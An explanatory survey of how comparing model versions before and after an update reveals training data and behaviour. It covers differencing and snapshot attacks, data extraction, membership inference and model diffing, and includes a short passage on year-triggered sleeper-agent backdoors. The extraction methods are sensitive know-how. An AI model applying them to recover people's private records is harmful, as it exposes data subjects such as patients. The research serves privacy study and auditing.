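# What comparing model versions before and after an update reveals about their training

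## What is compared when two versions of a model are compared?

Comparing two versions of an AI model can show what the training between them did. Developers seldom leave a model unchanged, and they save a new copy each time they train it further. Someone who has the copies from before and after can look at where they differ and infer the cause. Privacy researchers study this comparison as an attack, because the differences can expose the data used in the training. Safety researchers study it as an inspection tool, because the differences can expose behaviour that the training introduced, including behaviour that someone planted and wants to keep hidden.

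A version, also called a snapshot or checkpoint, is a copy of a model saved at a particular time. An update is any further training or retraining that turns one version into the next. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) begin with three common cases. A company retrains the predictive keyboard on its phones to keep up with the news. An organisation adapts a public model to its own email. A user asks for the deletion of personal data, as European law allows, and the company retrains the model without it. In each case an outsider can end up with both versions, because old copies remain on phones and a public starting model remains available.

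### What training changes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The probability of a token with logit z is exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The model computes the logits from the text through a stack of layers, using weights that number from millions to a trillion.

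Training changes the model's weights. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicted some text (the loss) and calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss (the gradient). It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss.

Fine-tuning means continuing this process on an existing model, the base model, with a smaller and deliberately chosen set of data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) wanted to make a model favour bears. They had another model write 10,000 documents in the style of web pages, encyclopedia articles and medical abstracts that mention the popularity of bears only in passing. One describes an autumn festival and mentions that bear-shaped lanterns are the children's favourite. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the roughly 8,000 documents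 that passed filtering. They then measured the probability the model gave to the word "bear" after openings such as "My favorite animal species is the".

Like many people who fine-tune models, Tang and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model, while the original weights stayed frozen. Suppose a weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 consists of a matrix B with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and a matrix A with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training sets only 16,000 numbers. The adapted model uses W + BA, up to a fixed scaling factor, wherever the base model used W. Tang and colleagues used rank 128 for the bear model and rank 8 for the models that later learned from it. An adapter is convenient for comparing versions because the product BA is already the difference between the two models.

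### Outputs, activations and weights

An analyst can compare two versions at three depths, and each asks for more access than the one before.

The outputs are the easiest to get. Anyone who can query both versions can compare their answers, provided the developer has not withdrawn the older one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to compare many pairs of answers and describe the systematic differences in plain language. The method needs only text, so it works on commercial models whose owners do not release the weights.

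Comparing only written answers can miss a good deal, though. Suppose that, after "My favorite animal species is the", the base model gives "bear" a probability of 0.1 per cent and the updated model gives it 3 per cent, while "dog" stays the most likely answer in both at 20 per cent. A user who always receives the most likely word sees no change. If answers are drawn at random, it would take about 33 of them, on average, to get the first "bear" from the updated model. Comparing the probabilities reveals the thirtyfold rise with a single prompt. *Diff Mining* (2026) relies on the same observation, and adds that the logits can shift even on text unrelated to the behaviour in question. Seeing these numbers requires a service that reports them or a copy of the model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any text to both versions and see the full list of probabilities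 each time, which is more than many commercial services provide.

Two versions can also be compared by their internal activations. As a model reads a token, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called its activation. An analyst runs the same text through both versions and subtracts one version's activation from the other's at the same layer and token. This requires either the weights and the hardware to run them or the developer's cooperation. The resulting vector is unlabelled, so analysts use several methods to try to identify what has changed, including the crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of concepts for both models.

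An analyst with both model files can compute the weight difference, ΔW, by subtracting each earlier weight matrix from the updated one, without running either model. The difference covers everything the update changed, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which question would bring out the new behaviour. However, a single changed weight means nothing on its own. Access to both sets of weights is more common than one might expect. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that Meta published the weights of both the base and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, and DeepSeek did the same for its reasoning model R1 and the base model under it, but both kept the fine-tuning data secret. Anyone with the weights can also compute the activations and outputs.

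### Why two versions reveal more than one

Nine people earn an average of 50,000 a year. When a tenth joins them, the average rises to 52,000. Their total earnings have risen from 450,000 to 520,000, so the newcomer earns 70,000. Calculating this requires both averages, because with the second alone, the tenth salary could be anything from zero to 520,000.

OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a worked example from a project that builds privacy software, gives the general formula: the target's income equals n times the average income of all n people, minus (n − 1) times the average for everyone else. It also shows why a data holder has trouble spotting the attack. A request for "the average without this person" looks suspicious, but an attacker can instead ask for the average of everyone except 59-year-olds with a certain level of schooling, when the target is the only person who fits that description.

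The calculation works because the nine known salaries appear in both totals and cancel. Two versions of a model also share most of their history, and comparing them removes much of what they have in common. But a model is a far more complicated function of its data than an average is, so how much remains after the subtraction depends on how training turns data into weights.

### The weight difference as a blurred record of the data

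For a single step of plain gradient descent the answer is exact. Let θ₀ stand for all the weights before the step, x₁ to xₙ for the new records, and η for the learning rate, the number that sets how far each step goes. The weights after the step are

θ₁ = θ₀ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ₀),

where ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ₀) is the gradient of the loss on record i. Subtract θ₀ from both sides, and the weight difference is minus the learning rate times the average gradient on the new data. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove a set of results that begins from this identity. If the update used one record, the difference is that record's gradient, scaled. If it used thousands, the difference is their average, and here the salary sum has an exact counterpart: had two people joined the nine, the averages would give the total of their salaries and no way to split it.

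Changes to a model's embedding table can come close to showing which words were in the update's training text. The table holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and in many models a row gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the text. The rows that changed then amount to a list of the words in the update, unless the training program also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as many do. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a model that used the same table both to read tokens and to score the next one, so rows could change for tokens that never occurred in the text. Between two versions, 99.87 per cent of the table's 32,768 rows contained at least one changed entry, even though 97.7 per cent of its 67.1 million entries were identical to the last bit. An earlier draft of the paper had wrongly concluded from the identical entries that the update affected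 only a few words.

Real updates take many steps, each on a small batch of data and each starting from where the last one ended. Under plain gradient descent the weight difference is still a sum of gradients, but the program computed each of them at slightly different weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) splits the result into two main parts,

Δθ ≈ −η · G + η² · C,

where G adds up the gradients as they would have been at the starting weights and C corrects for the movement along the way. Since η is usually far below one, η² is much smaller still, and over a short update the first part tends to dominate. Longer runs give the correction more room to grow. Zhou and colleagues checked how well the simple picture holds on seven image benchmarks. The first pass through the data contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and the gradients of the first five passes all kept a cosine similarity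 above 0.8 with that of the first (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). That is encouraging, but these were image models, and the theory does not strictly cover Adam, a widely used method that rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients.

The weight difference loses detail about the training data because it sums many training steps, not because it lacks space. Morris and colleagues note that a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, while the data for fine-tuning often fits into less than one gigabyte. Because the steps are summed, testing a guess about the data is much easier than working out the data without one. Someone with a candidate text can compute the step that training on it would produce, which is minus the gradient of the loss on that text scaled by the learning rate, and check whether it points the same way as the weight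 difference.

### Continued training and retraining from a fresh start

All of this assumes that the later version was trained starting from the earlier version's weights. A developer can also start again from new random weights and train on the revised data. Requests to delete data are a common reason for doing so, since retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a record's influence.

Subtracting weights makes little sense when the two versions were trained from different random starts. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with their connections changes the file but not what the network computes. Unit 40 in one version therefore has no particular relation to unit 40 in the other, and ΔW mostly reflects the two starting points. Activations have the same problem unless the analyst first works out how the internal vectors of one version correspond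 to those of the other.

When a model is retrained from scratch, only the behaviour of the two versions can be compared directly, because both assign probabilities to the same tokens. The random start still adds noise to this comparison, since two models trained on identical data will disagree somewhat about almost every sentence. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that it helped to divide the rise in a token's probability by its earlier probability, and they recovered text both when the model was retrained from scratch and when the old version was trained further.

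An analyst who does not know the history of two models can test whether they share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that use weights and activations to check whether two models were trained from independent random initializations. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, and they still worked when one model in a pair had been fine-tuned at length.

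### Where the two lines of work come from

The privacy research grew out of attacks on published statistics. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for lay readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), gives an invented example. In March, a professor with access to student records writes that 202 of the university's 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over $350,000. In April, another professor with the same access, unaware of the first article, reports 201 out of 3,004. A student who reads both articles concludes that one freshman from a rich family has left, asks around, and learns his name. Statisticians call this use of two individually harmless totals a differencing attack. A snapshot attack applies the same idea to machine learning by comparing two versions of a model.

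Safety researchers took the idea of "model diffing" from programming, where a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program so that reviewers don't have to reread all of it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic's interpretability team, traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, a co-author of the note, led that team. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), an early public description, describes the aim as letting an overseer follow how a model changes during training. The hope, as Lindsey and colleagues put it, is that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model the same, so that inspecting the changes is far less work than inspecting the whole model.

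The term's meaning has since broadened. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes a narrow meaning, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Kempf and colleagues also apply the term to comparisons of written answers. The broad sense, any study of what changed between two models in behaviour or inside them, is more useful.

Some changes are hard for an inspector to find because ordinary testing misses them. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a "sleeper agent" that behaves normally when the year is 2023 but follows a hidden, dangerous policy when it is 2024. A thousand test questions set in 2023 might reveal no difference between this model and its base, although their weights differ regardless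 of the questions asked.

To test whether a method catches such things, researchers need models whose alterations they already know. In the Clarity team's "auditing game", which Hubinger describes, one researcher altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then had to identify the alteration by examining the model's internals, without looking at its errors. Researchers now use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known odd behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on ten of them, including models trained to believe invented facts.

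A good test also needs a control model, fine-tuned in the same way but without the planted behaviour. Tang and colleagues trained a "placebo" model on documents they matched one to one with the bear documents for style and length. These documents mention no animals, and a neutral detail replaces the bears, such as a lighthouse on a team's uniform patch. If both models shift from the base model in the same direction, the bears did not cause that shift.

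## Can the training data of an update be recovered from the versions before and after it?

Recovering training data can mean getting back the exact text or images, learning what they were about, or finding other data that would train a similar model. Exact text matters most for privacy, since it may contain a name or a diagnosis. An auditor may need only the topic, and a competitor who wants to copy a model may need only data that has a similar effect. Researchers have had some success with all three, but exact recovery has worked under far fewer conditions.

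Two groups opened the subject at about the same time. One attacked classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the other attacked language models.

### An attack model trained on changed outputs

Suppose a company updates a ten-class photograph classifier with newly collected photographs. An attacker can send the classifier images and read the ten probabilities it returns for each, but cannot see its weights. In *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sends the same 100 images before and after the update and subtracts one set of probabilities from the other, which gives a list of 1,000 numbers.

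Salem and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the new photographs from those numbers, because no formula can. The network's encoder compresses the 1,000 numbers to 64, and its decoder turns those 64 into a guess about the update. The decoder's design depends on what the attacker wants to know.

Training this network takes thousands of examples of updates with known contents, and the attacker has none from the company. The attacker therefore builds an imitation of the company's classifier, called a shadow model, and makes 10,000 copies of it, each updated on different images. Each copy supplies one training example, pairing the change in its answers with the images that caused it. The attacker needs data much like the company's for this to work. In the main experiments, the shadow model also had the same architecture as the company's classifier.

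Salem and colleagues tried four attacks on three datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, and Instagram check-ins in New York, from which the classifier predicts the type of place. In the two simplest attacks, the update consisted of a single example. The attacker identified its class correctly 96 per cent of the time for photographs (random guessing would score about 10 per cent), 97 per cent for check-ins (about 29) and 68 per cent for digits (about 10). Reconstructing the example was harder. For photographs, the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the original was 0.014, about half the error from picking a random photograph of the right class. A network given the original to copy had an error of 0.0043.

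The other two attacks dealt with updates of up to 100 examples. One estimated how many examples belonged to each class. For updates of 100 photographs, it identified the most common class 29 per cent of the time, almost three times the rate of random guessing. The other attack aimed to reconstruct all 100 images. Its decoder generated 20,000 candidates, and a clustering program sorted them into 100 groups and kept one from each. During training, the researchers penalised the decoder for the distance between each real image and the nearest generated one, to keep it from repeating a few typical images.

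The reconstructed photographs were blurry but often had the right background and shape. For digits, the error was only 5.5 per cent lower than that of guessing the average of all digits of the same class. An average tends to have a low error under this measure, so beating it suggests that the attack recovered a little information about individual digits.

The attack can work with an imperfect imitation of the target model. When Salem and colleagues built the shadow model from check-ins in Los Angeles and attacked the New York classifier, the accuracy of naming a single example's class fell from 97 to 89 per cent. Using a shadow model with a different architecture lowered accuracy by less than 2 per cent. The size of the update is a more serious limit, because none of the experiments used more than 100 new examples, and fine-tuning sets for language models commonly contain thousands.

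### Searching for phrases whose probability rose

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues searched directly for phrases to which the newer version of a language model assigns a higher probability than the older one. An attacker with both versions can do this without similar data or shadow models, because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

They gave each phrase a differential score. For a phrase of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, with M as the old version and M′ as the new one, the score is

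DS = Σᵢ [M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)].

The differential score of a phrase adds up how much the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, rises after the update. Each token can add at most 1, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. The relative version of the score divides each rise by the token's old probability, which gives more weight to tokens that were improbable before the update. The differential rank of a phrase is the number of phrases of the same length with a higher score, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0.

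In an invented example, a company updates a model on internal email about the resignation of someone called Marlow. The update might change the probabilities of a few words as follows.

| Text so far | Next word | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Marlow | 0.01 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| (nothing) | we | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| (nothing) | the | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
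| Marlow | resigned | 0.02 | 0.60 | +0.58 |
| Marlow | said | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| we | met | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |

"Marlow resigned" scores 0.04 + 0.58 = 0.62, and "we met" scores 0.03. An attacker with only the new version would have to rely on probability, which is higher for "we met" (0.31 × 0.22 = 0.068) than for "Marlow resigned" (0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03).

The attacker doesn't know which phrases to score and can't score them all, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore used beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time. It first scores every word as a possible first word and keeps the best few. If it keeps two words in the example, they are "Marlow" and "we". It then extends each of these with every word in the vocabulary, adds the new change to the running score, and again keeps the best. "Marlow resigned"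 now has the highest score. The search repeats this step until the phrases reach the chosen length. In the experiments, it usually started with the whole vocabulary and halved the number of phrases it kept at each step.

The method's weakness is that a phrase must look promising from its first word to be found. If the secret had been "the merger collapsed", a narrow search would have dropped it immediately, because "the" became slightly less likely after the update.

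### What the search recovered

To measure leakage exactly, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added canaries to the new version's training data. A canary is a made-up record, here a five-word sentence such as "nurses nervously trusted incompetent graduates". They trained the models on news text, Reddit comments or Wikipedia articles, and repeated each canary a set number of times.

The search recovered canaries even when they made up only about one token in a million. In the 20 million tokens of Reddit data, that meant five copies of one sentence. But at this frequency, only canaries made entirely of rare words scored high. On the Reddit data, they scored 2.83 with a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, and 3.22 with a small transformer, the kind now in general use. Canaries that included common words scored between 0.18 and 0.74. With a hundred times as many copies, nearly all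 the Reddit canaries scored above 2.8. The highest score was 3.99 out of a possible 5, because the first word of a canary has no context to make it likely, so it adds almost nothing to the score.

The researchers also used real messages. They trained one version on the Reddit comments and another, from scratch, on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurs six times in those messages and never in the Reddit data. When the attacker supplied the word "Turkey", a search using both versions returned the full phrase as its second result. When the attacker searched the new version alone, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results, and it reached the top 100 only when the attacker supplied "Turkey searched an". The paper gives the size of this update as 25,000 tokens in its introduction and about 430,000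 in its description of the experiments.

When the attacker did not supply the word "Turkey", the search missed the phrase, even though it scored higher than all but seven of the results the search returned. The two versions therefore contained evidence of the phrase that the search failed to find. Other phrases needed more help. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, came first only when the attacker supplied four of its five words. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurs twice, needed five of its six words to reach the top three. The word "the" was as common in the Reddit data as in the messages, so it added little to the score, and the search tended to drop the phrase at that point. An attacker who already has five of the six words gains little from recovering the sixth, except confirmation that the sentence was in the data.

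The topic was much easier to recover. Without a prompt, comparing the versions before and after an update on hockey messages produced "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". But many high-scoring phrases were not quotations. The researchers closely examined ten phrases from the Middle East update, and only three occur word for word in the messages. One is "Center for Policy Research", which appears 93 times, largely in email signatures. "Partition of northern Israel" never occurs (the closest match is "shelling of northern Israel"), and neither does "Arab governments invaded Turkey". An attacker who has only the search results cannot tell made-up phrases like these from real quotations.

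To check how much the second version contributed, the researchers compared phrases from the two-version search with phrases from each version alone. They used simple word-sequence statistics to judge whether a phrase looked more like the newsgroup or Reddit. When they had retrained the new version from scratch, only the two-version search produced phrases that clearly resembled the newsgroup. When they had continued training the old version on the messages, searching the new version alone also revealed some of them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, cites later experiments by More and colleagues in which access to several checkpoints increased the amount of training data an attacker could extract.

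### Continued training and dilution

Continued training exposed canaries more than retraining did. At a frequency of one token in 100,000, a canary that mixed rare and common words scored about 3.03 after retraining and between 3.25 and 3.56 after continued training. At one in a million, the scores were about 0.22 and between 0.34 and 0.52. This is to be expected, because the last steps of continued training depend only on the new data, while retraining mixes the new data with everything else.

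Adding a lot of harmless data to an update does not reliably hide the private data in it. With retraining, it made almost no difference, even when the harmless addition was as large as the original dataset. With continued training, it helped hide some phrases but not others. "Little resistance was offered", which occurs 12 times in the Middle East messages, had a relative score of 215 when the update contained only those messages. The score fell to 2 when the researchers added ordinary Reddit comments equal to a tenth of the original data, far below the 25 it got from retraining on the same mixture. "Center for Policy Research" fell from 277 to 151, which was still above its retraining score of 97. Continued training therefore gives an attacker a reliable advantage for canaries and frequent phrases, but not for everything in the data.

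The comparison also works best when the two versions are consecutive. After another round of training on public data, the mixed canary's score dropped from 3.27 to 0.26.

### A public base model as the earlier version

These early language models were tiny by current standards. Recent studies of larger models treat the public base model as the earlier version.

In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses. Such pairs can be expensive to produce, and a competitor could use stolen ones to train a rival model. The attacker knows part or all of an instruction and wants the response paired with it, or the reverse.

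Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, then tried to recover the training responses by giving it 10,000 of the training instructions. None of its answers matched exactly. In a second test, on 100 instructions, they gave the model the correct response up to a given word and asked only for the next token, and it was right 83 per cent of the time. The model had retained much of the data, but one early deviation was enough to prevent an exact match. If the training response to a programming task opens with the code and the model opens with "Here's", the rest is likely to differ too.

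The method looks for places where an answer may have gone wrong. The attacker first records the fine-tuned model's most likely answer, with the probability of each token, and marks up to ten tokens with a probability below 0.8. At each marked token, the attacker makes the model use its second most likely token instead and continue from there. The attacker collects these alternative answers and produces a similar set with the base model. The attacker then keeps two answers from the fine-tuned model's set. The one closest on average to the base model's answers is meant to catch training examples that the model learned only weakly, and the one least like the rest of its own set is meant to catch examples it learned thoroughly.

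Li and colleagues measured success mainly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 3,000 mathematics problems, their method scored 0.445 when given the full instruction, compared with 0.390 for asking directly and 0.413 for a version of the differential-score search. Across all their settings, the average gain was 9.96 per cent over asking directly and 5.73 per cent over the differential-score search, which also needed 6.4 times as much computation as their method. Recovering instructions from responses was harder, since many questions can have the same answer.

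These are modest gains in similarity to the training text. A competent model's answer would share many words even with a training solution the model had never seen, because both solve the same problem. The base model also contributes less than the method's name suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with Gemma, an unrelated model from Google, the BLEU score in one test went from 0.465 to 0.463. If the gain came from cancelling out the history that two versions share, an unrelated model should have done much worse. The base model seems to serve mostly as an example of how a model without the special training would answer. The attacker also keeps one answer for being unlike the others, without using the base model to choose it. That answer was the better match in 46 per cent of cases when recovering responses and 69 per cent when recovering instructions.

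The study covered only full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, but not LoRA adapters. Adapters can also leak information about their training data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites work in which an attacker used the base model as a reference to detect, with fair success, which records were used to train a LoRA adapter.

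### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, make much heavier use of the base model. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, subtracts the base model's preferences at every token while the fine-tuned model writes. Each candidate for the next token gets the score

(1 + β) · log p_new − β · log p_base,

where p_new and p_base are its probabilities in the two versions and β sets the strength of the subtraction. With β = 1, this amounts to squaring the new probability and dividing by the old one. In the earlier example of a model that had come to favour bears, "bear" rose from 0.1 to 3 per cent while "dog" stayed at 20 per cent. The calculation gives 0.03² / 0.001 = 0.9 for "bear" and 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.2 for "dog", so the program now picks "bear" four and a half times as often as "dog". To keep out nonsense,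 it considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's first choice.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the data was about. Brzozowski and colleagues gave each model either no opening text or a single word such as "The" or "It", and left out the formatting that marks a conversation. They collected 50 texts per model and had a language model summarise what the fine-tuning had been about. A separate run of the same language model graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific details from the training data, such as a name or a number.

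They tested 20 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Other researchers had fine-tuned these models with LoRA on generated documents about invented facts, on subjects such as cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models.

Subtracting the base model mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, raising its average grade from 1.82 to 3.49. Part of that difference arises because the filter on unlikely tokens also removes much of the fine-tuned content when the subtraction doesn't amplify it. Without the filter, the gain was smaller, from 3.13 with no subtraction to 4.36 with the best setting. For the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, the standard settings raised the grade from 3.71 to 4.31.

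The method also recovered details that nobody had meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output of models trained on all five subjects, because the language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her name. In four of the subjects, she appears in between 25 and 56 per cent of the documents, and the attack often recovered her name. She appears in only 0.5 per cent of the documents about cakes, but in 49 per cent of the texts recovered for that subject. So a name that appears often in the output may have been rare in the training data.

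Nearly empty prompts worked here, but Li and colleagues found no genuine match with their training pairs when they used prompts unrelated to the data, which were 10,000 random snippets of web text and 10,000 requests to repeat a word forever. Two differences may explain this. They did not subtract the base model in that test, and their 3,000 pairs covered many different problems, while each set of documents about invented facts covered one subject. Training data is easier to recover when an update keeps repeating the same facts than when each record appears once. Brzozowski and colleagues did get good results on more varied data, with small models fine-tuned on reasoning exercises, but their task was to identify the type of exercise and its format. For three of the five models trained on worked reasoning, they failed to notice that the data contained any reasoning steps.

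The method requires the full list of token probabilities from both versions, so it doesn't work with services that return only the few most likely tokens. An analyst who needs only the topic of the training data can instead use *Diff Mining*, which doesn't generate text. It collects the logit differences between the two versions over a large body of text and ranks the tokens that the update made more likely.

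### Finding matching documents with the weight difference

Morris and colleagues developed SELECT, a method that searches a public collection for documents that could together stand in for the secret training data. It builds on the test described earlier, which compares a candidate text's gradient with the weight difference.

In the main experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort news into four categories, using 10,000 items from the AG News dataset as the secret data. The public collection was 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. The attacker first has the fine-tuned model assign a category to each passage, then computes the passage's gradient using only the model's last layer and compresses it to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Because a passage's gradient may change during training, the attacker repeats the calculation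 at several points on a straight line between the two versions' weights.

Then the attacker picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the one that best aligns the combined training step of all the passages so far with the weight difference. A new model trained on the set that SELECT picked got 80 per cent of news items right, compared with 88 per cent for the real data and 66 per cent for 1,000 random passages. Training on the 1,000 passages that individually matched best gave only 48 per cent, since such passages tend to resemble one another.

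The same method did less well on other tasks. On a dataset with 14 categories of factual articles, accuracy rose from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 88 per cent with the real data. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives 50 per cent, accuracy rose from 55 to 64 per cent, compared with 81 per cent with the real data.

Morris and colleagues also tried models that write text, fine-tuned on web pages from a collection called MSMARCO. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, random documents gave 3.3, the documents SELECT chose gave 2.3 and the real data gave 2.0. Choosing the documents that were easiest to predict, a far simpler rule, gave 2.8. For the version with 1 billion weights, that rule gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's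 2.61. Using the weight difference clearly helped in the larger model, but much of the improvement over random documents was available without it.

None of this recovers the original text. In the news experiment, the selected passages shared 85 per cent of their vocabulary with the real data, against 82 per cent for random passages. A measure of the distance in meaning fell from 1.11 to 1.07, but it dropped to 0.685 when the researchers tested it by replacing a whole selection with real training examples. The selected passages resembled the real data in their effect on the model, but were only a little closer to it in meaning.

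An attacker can find a useful substitute for the training data only if the collection they search contains one. When Morris and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia passages with film reviews, accuracy on the news task fell to 36 per cent. They also mixed the real training data into the public documents, and results improved as its share grew. An attacker who suspects that the secret data came from a particular public source might therefore use the method to find the actual records.

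### Estimating the mixture of topics

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, adapted the same idea to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several known categories. The analyst needs labelled samples from the source of the training data. As in SELECT, the method uses points on a straight line between the two versions. At each point, it measures how strongly training on each sample would push the model towards the fine-tuned version, and it averages the results by category. A small network, trained on other fine-tuned models with known mixtures, converts these averages into estimated shares.

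The researchers fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small older models, on 40 mixtures from each of four datasets. For BERT, the estimated share of a category was off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for a guess that all categories had equal shares. For GPT-2, the error was 10.4 points, a much smaller improvement on the same guess.

A comparison of outputs came close to these results for BERT. The analyst counts, by category, the samples that the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base model. The error was 6.3 points for BERT but 14.1 for GPT-2, hardly better than assuming equal shares. Huang and colleagues have not tested their method on large language models, which developers often fine-tune in several stages with different objectives. In those cases, a straight line between the first and last versions may poorly approximate the path that training took.

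## Can a series of versions show whether one person's record was used, and what limits this?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as one patient's clinic letter, tries to find out whether a model's training data included it. This is a smaller goal than recovering unknown text, but success can be just as harmful. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a woman's letter was in the data learns her diagnosis. Someone with every version of the model may also find out which update included the letter, and so roughly when she became a patient.

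### A test with two kinds of error

The attacker computes a score for the record and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a "member" guess for a record the developer never used, and a false negative is a "non-member" guess for one the developer did use. A stricter threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. The AUC summarises a test over all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

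Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which understates the problem of false positives when members are rare. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 patients are members. A test that flags 80 per cent of members and 5 per cent of non-members will flag 80 members and 495 non-members.

The usual score is the loss, because a model tends to predict a text better after training on it. But a low loss from a single version may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Almost any model gives a low loss to a letter full of stock phrases. An unusual letter may keep a fairly high loss even after training. An earlier version helps because it shows how hard each letter was to predict before the update.

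### Combining the scores of successive versions

Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, combine the two scores by subtraction or division. If s₀ is the record's score under the old version and s₁ its score under the new one, then

difference = s₁ − s₀  and  ratio = (s₁ + c) / (s₀ + c),

where c is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose the loss on the stock letter goes from 0.50 to 0.45 and the loss on the unusual letter from 3.0 to 2.0. The new version alone makes the stock letter look like the member. The comparison points to the unusual one, whose loss fell by a third.

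Whether to subtract or divide the two versions' losses depends on the loss function. Jagielski and colleagues worked out how one training step on a single record changes that record's loss. If the loss is the squared distance between the model's estimate and the record, the step multiplies it by (1 − 2η)², where η is the learning rate, so the ratio shows whether the record was used. If the loss is the plain distance, the step lowers it by exactly η, so the difference shows this instead. In their experiments, the ratio usually did better. They also proved that, under realistic assumptions, the old version doesn't help an attacker who learns only whether each version classified the record correctly, so the attacker needs the size of the change to benefit from it.

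Their clearest result comes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures and then updated it with 10 more. The best test using only the updated classifier was right 52 per cent of the time, and the best test using both versions was right 79 per cent of the time. With 320 new pictures, accuracy using both versions fell to 70 per cent. The 79 per cent figure depends on the generous assumption that the attacker has a pool of records, half of them members, and can set the threshold at the pool's median score. A more realistic attacker, who set the threshold by updating one shadow model and used the plain loss ratio, was right 72 per cent of the time on clothing, 68 on colour photographs, 60 on film reviews and 58 on shopping histories. Simple tests of the new version alone were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time.

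To find out which update a record belonged to, the attacker compares each pair of consecutive versions and looks for the largest change. After eight updates to the photograph classifier, this test correctly identified both membership and the update 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing.

Records are more exposed when an update teaches the model something unfamiliar. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles, using cats and aeroplanes, and updated it with birds and cars. As the shift grew from slight to complete, the ratio test's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 per cent. When the new classes resembled the old ones (dogs after cats, lorries after cars), accuracy fell from 69 to 56 per cent. A likely reason is that a model has to fit unfamiliar examples more closely, one by one, before it learns what they have in common.

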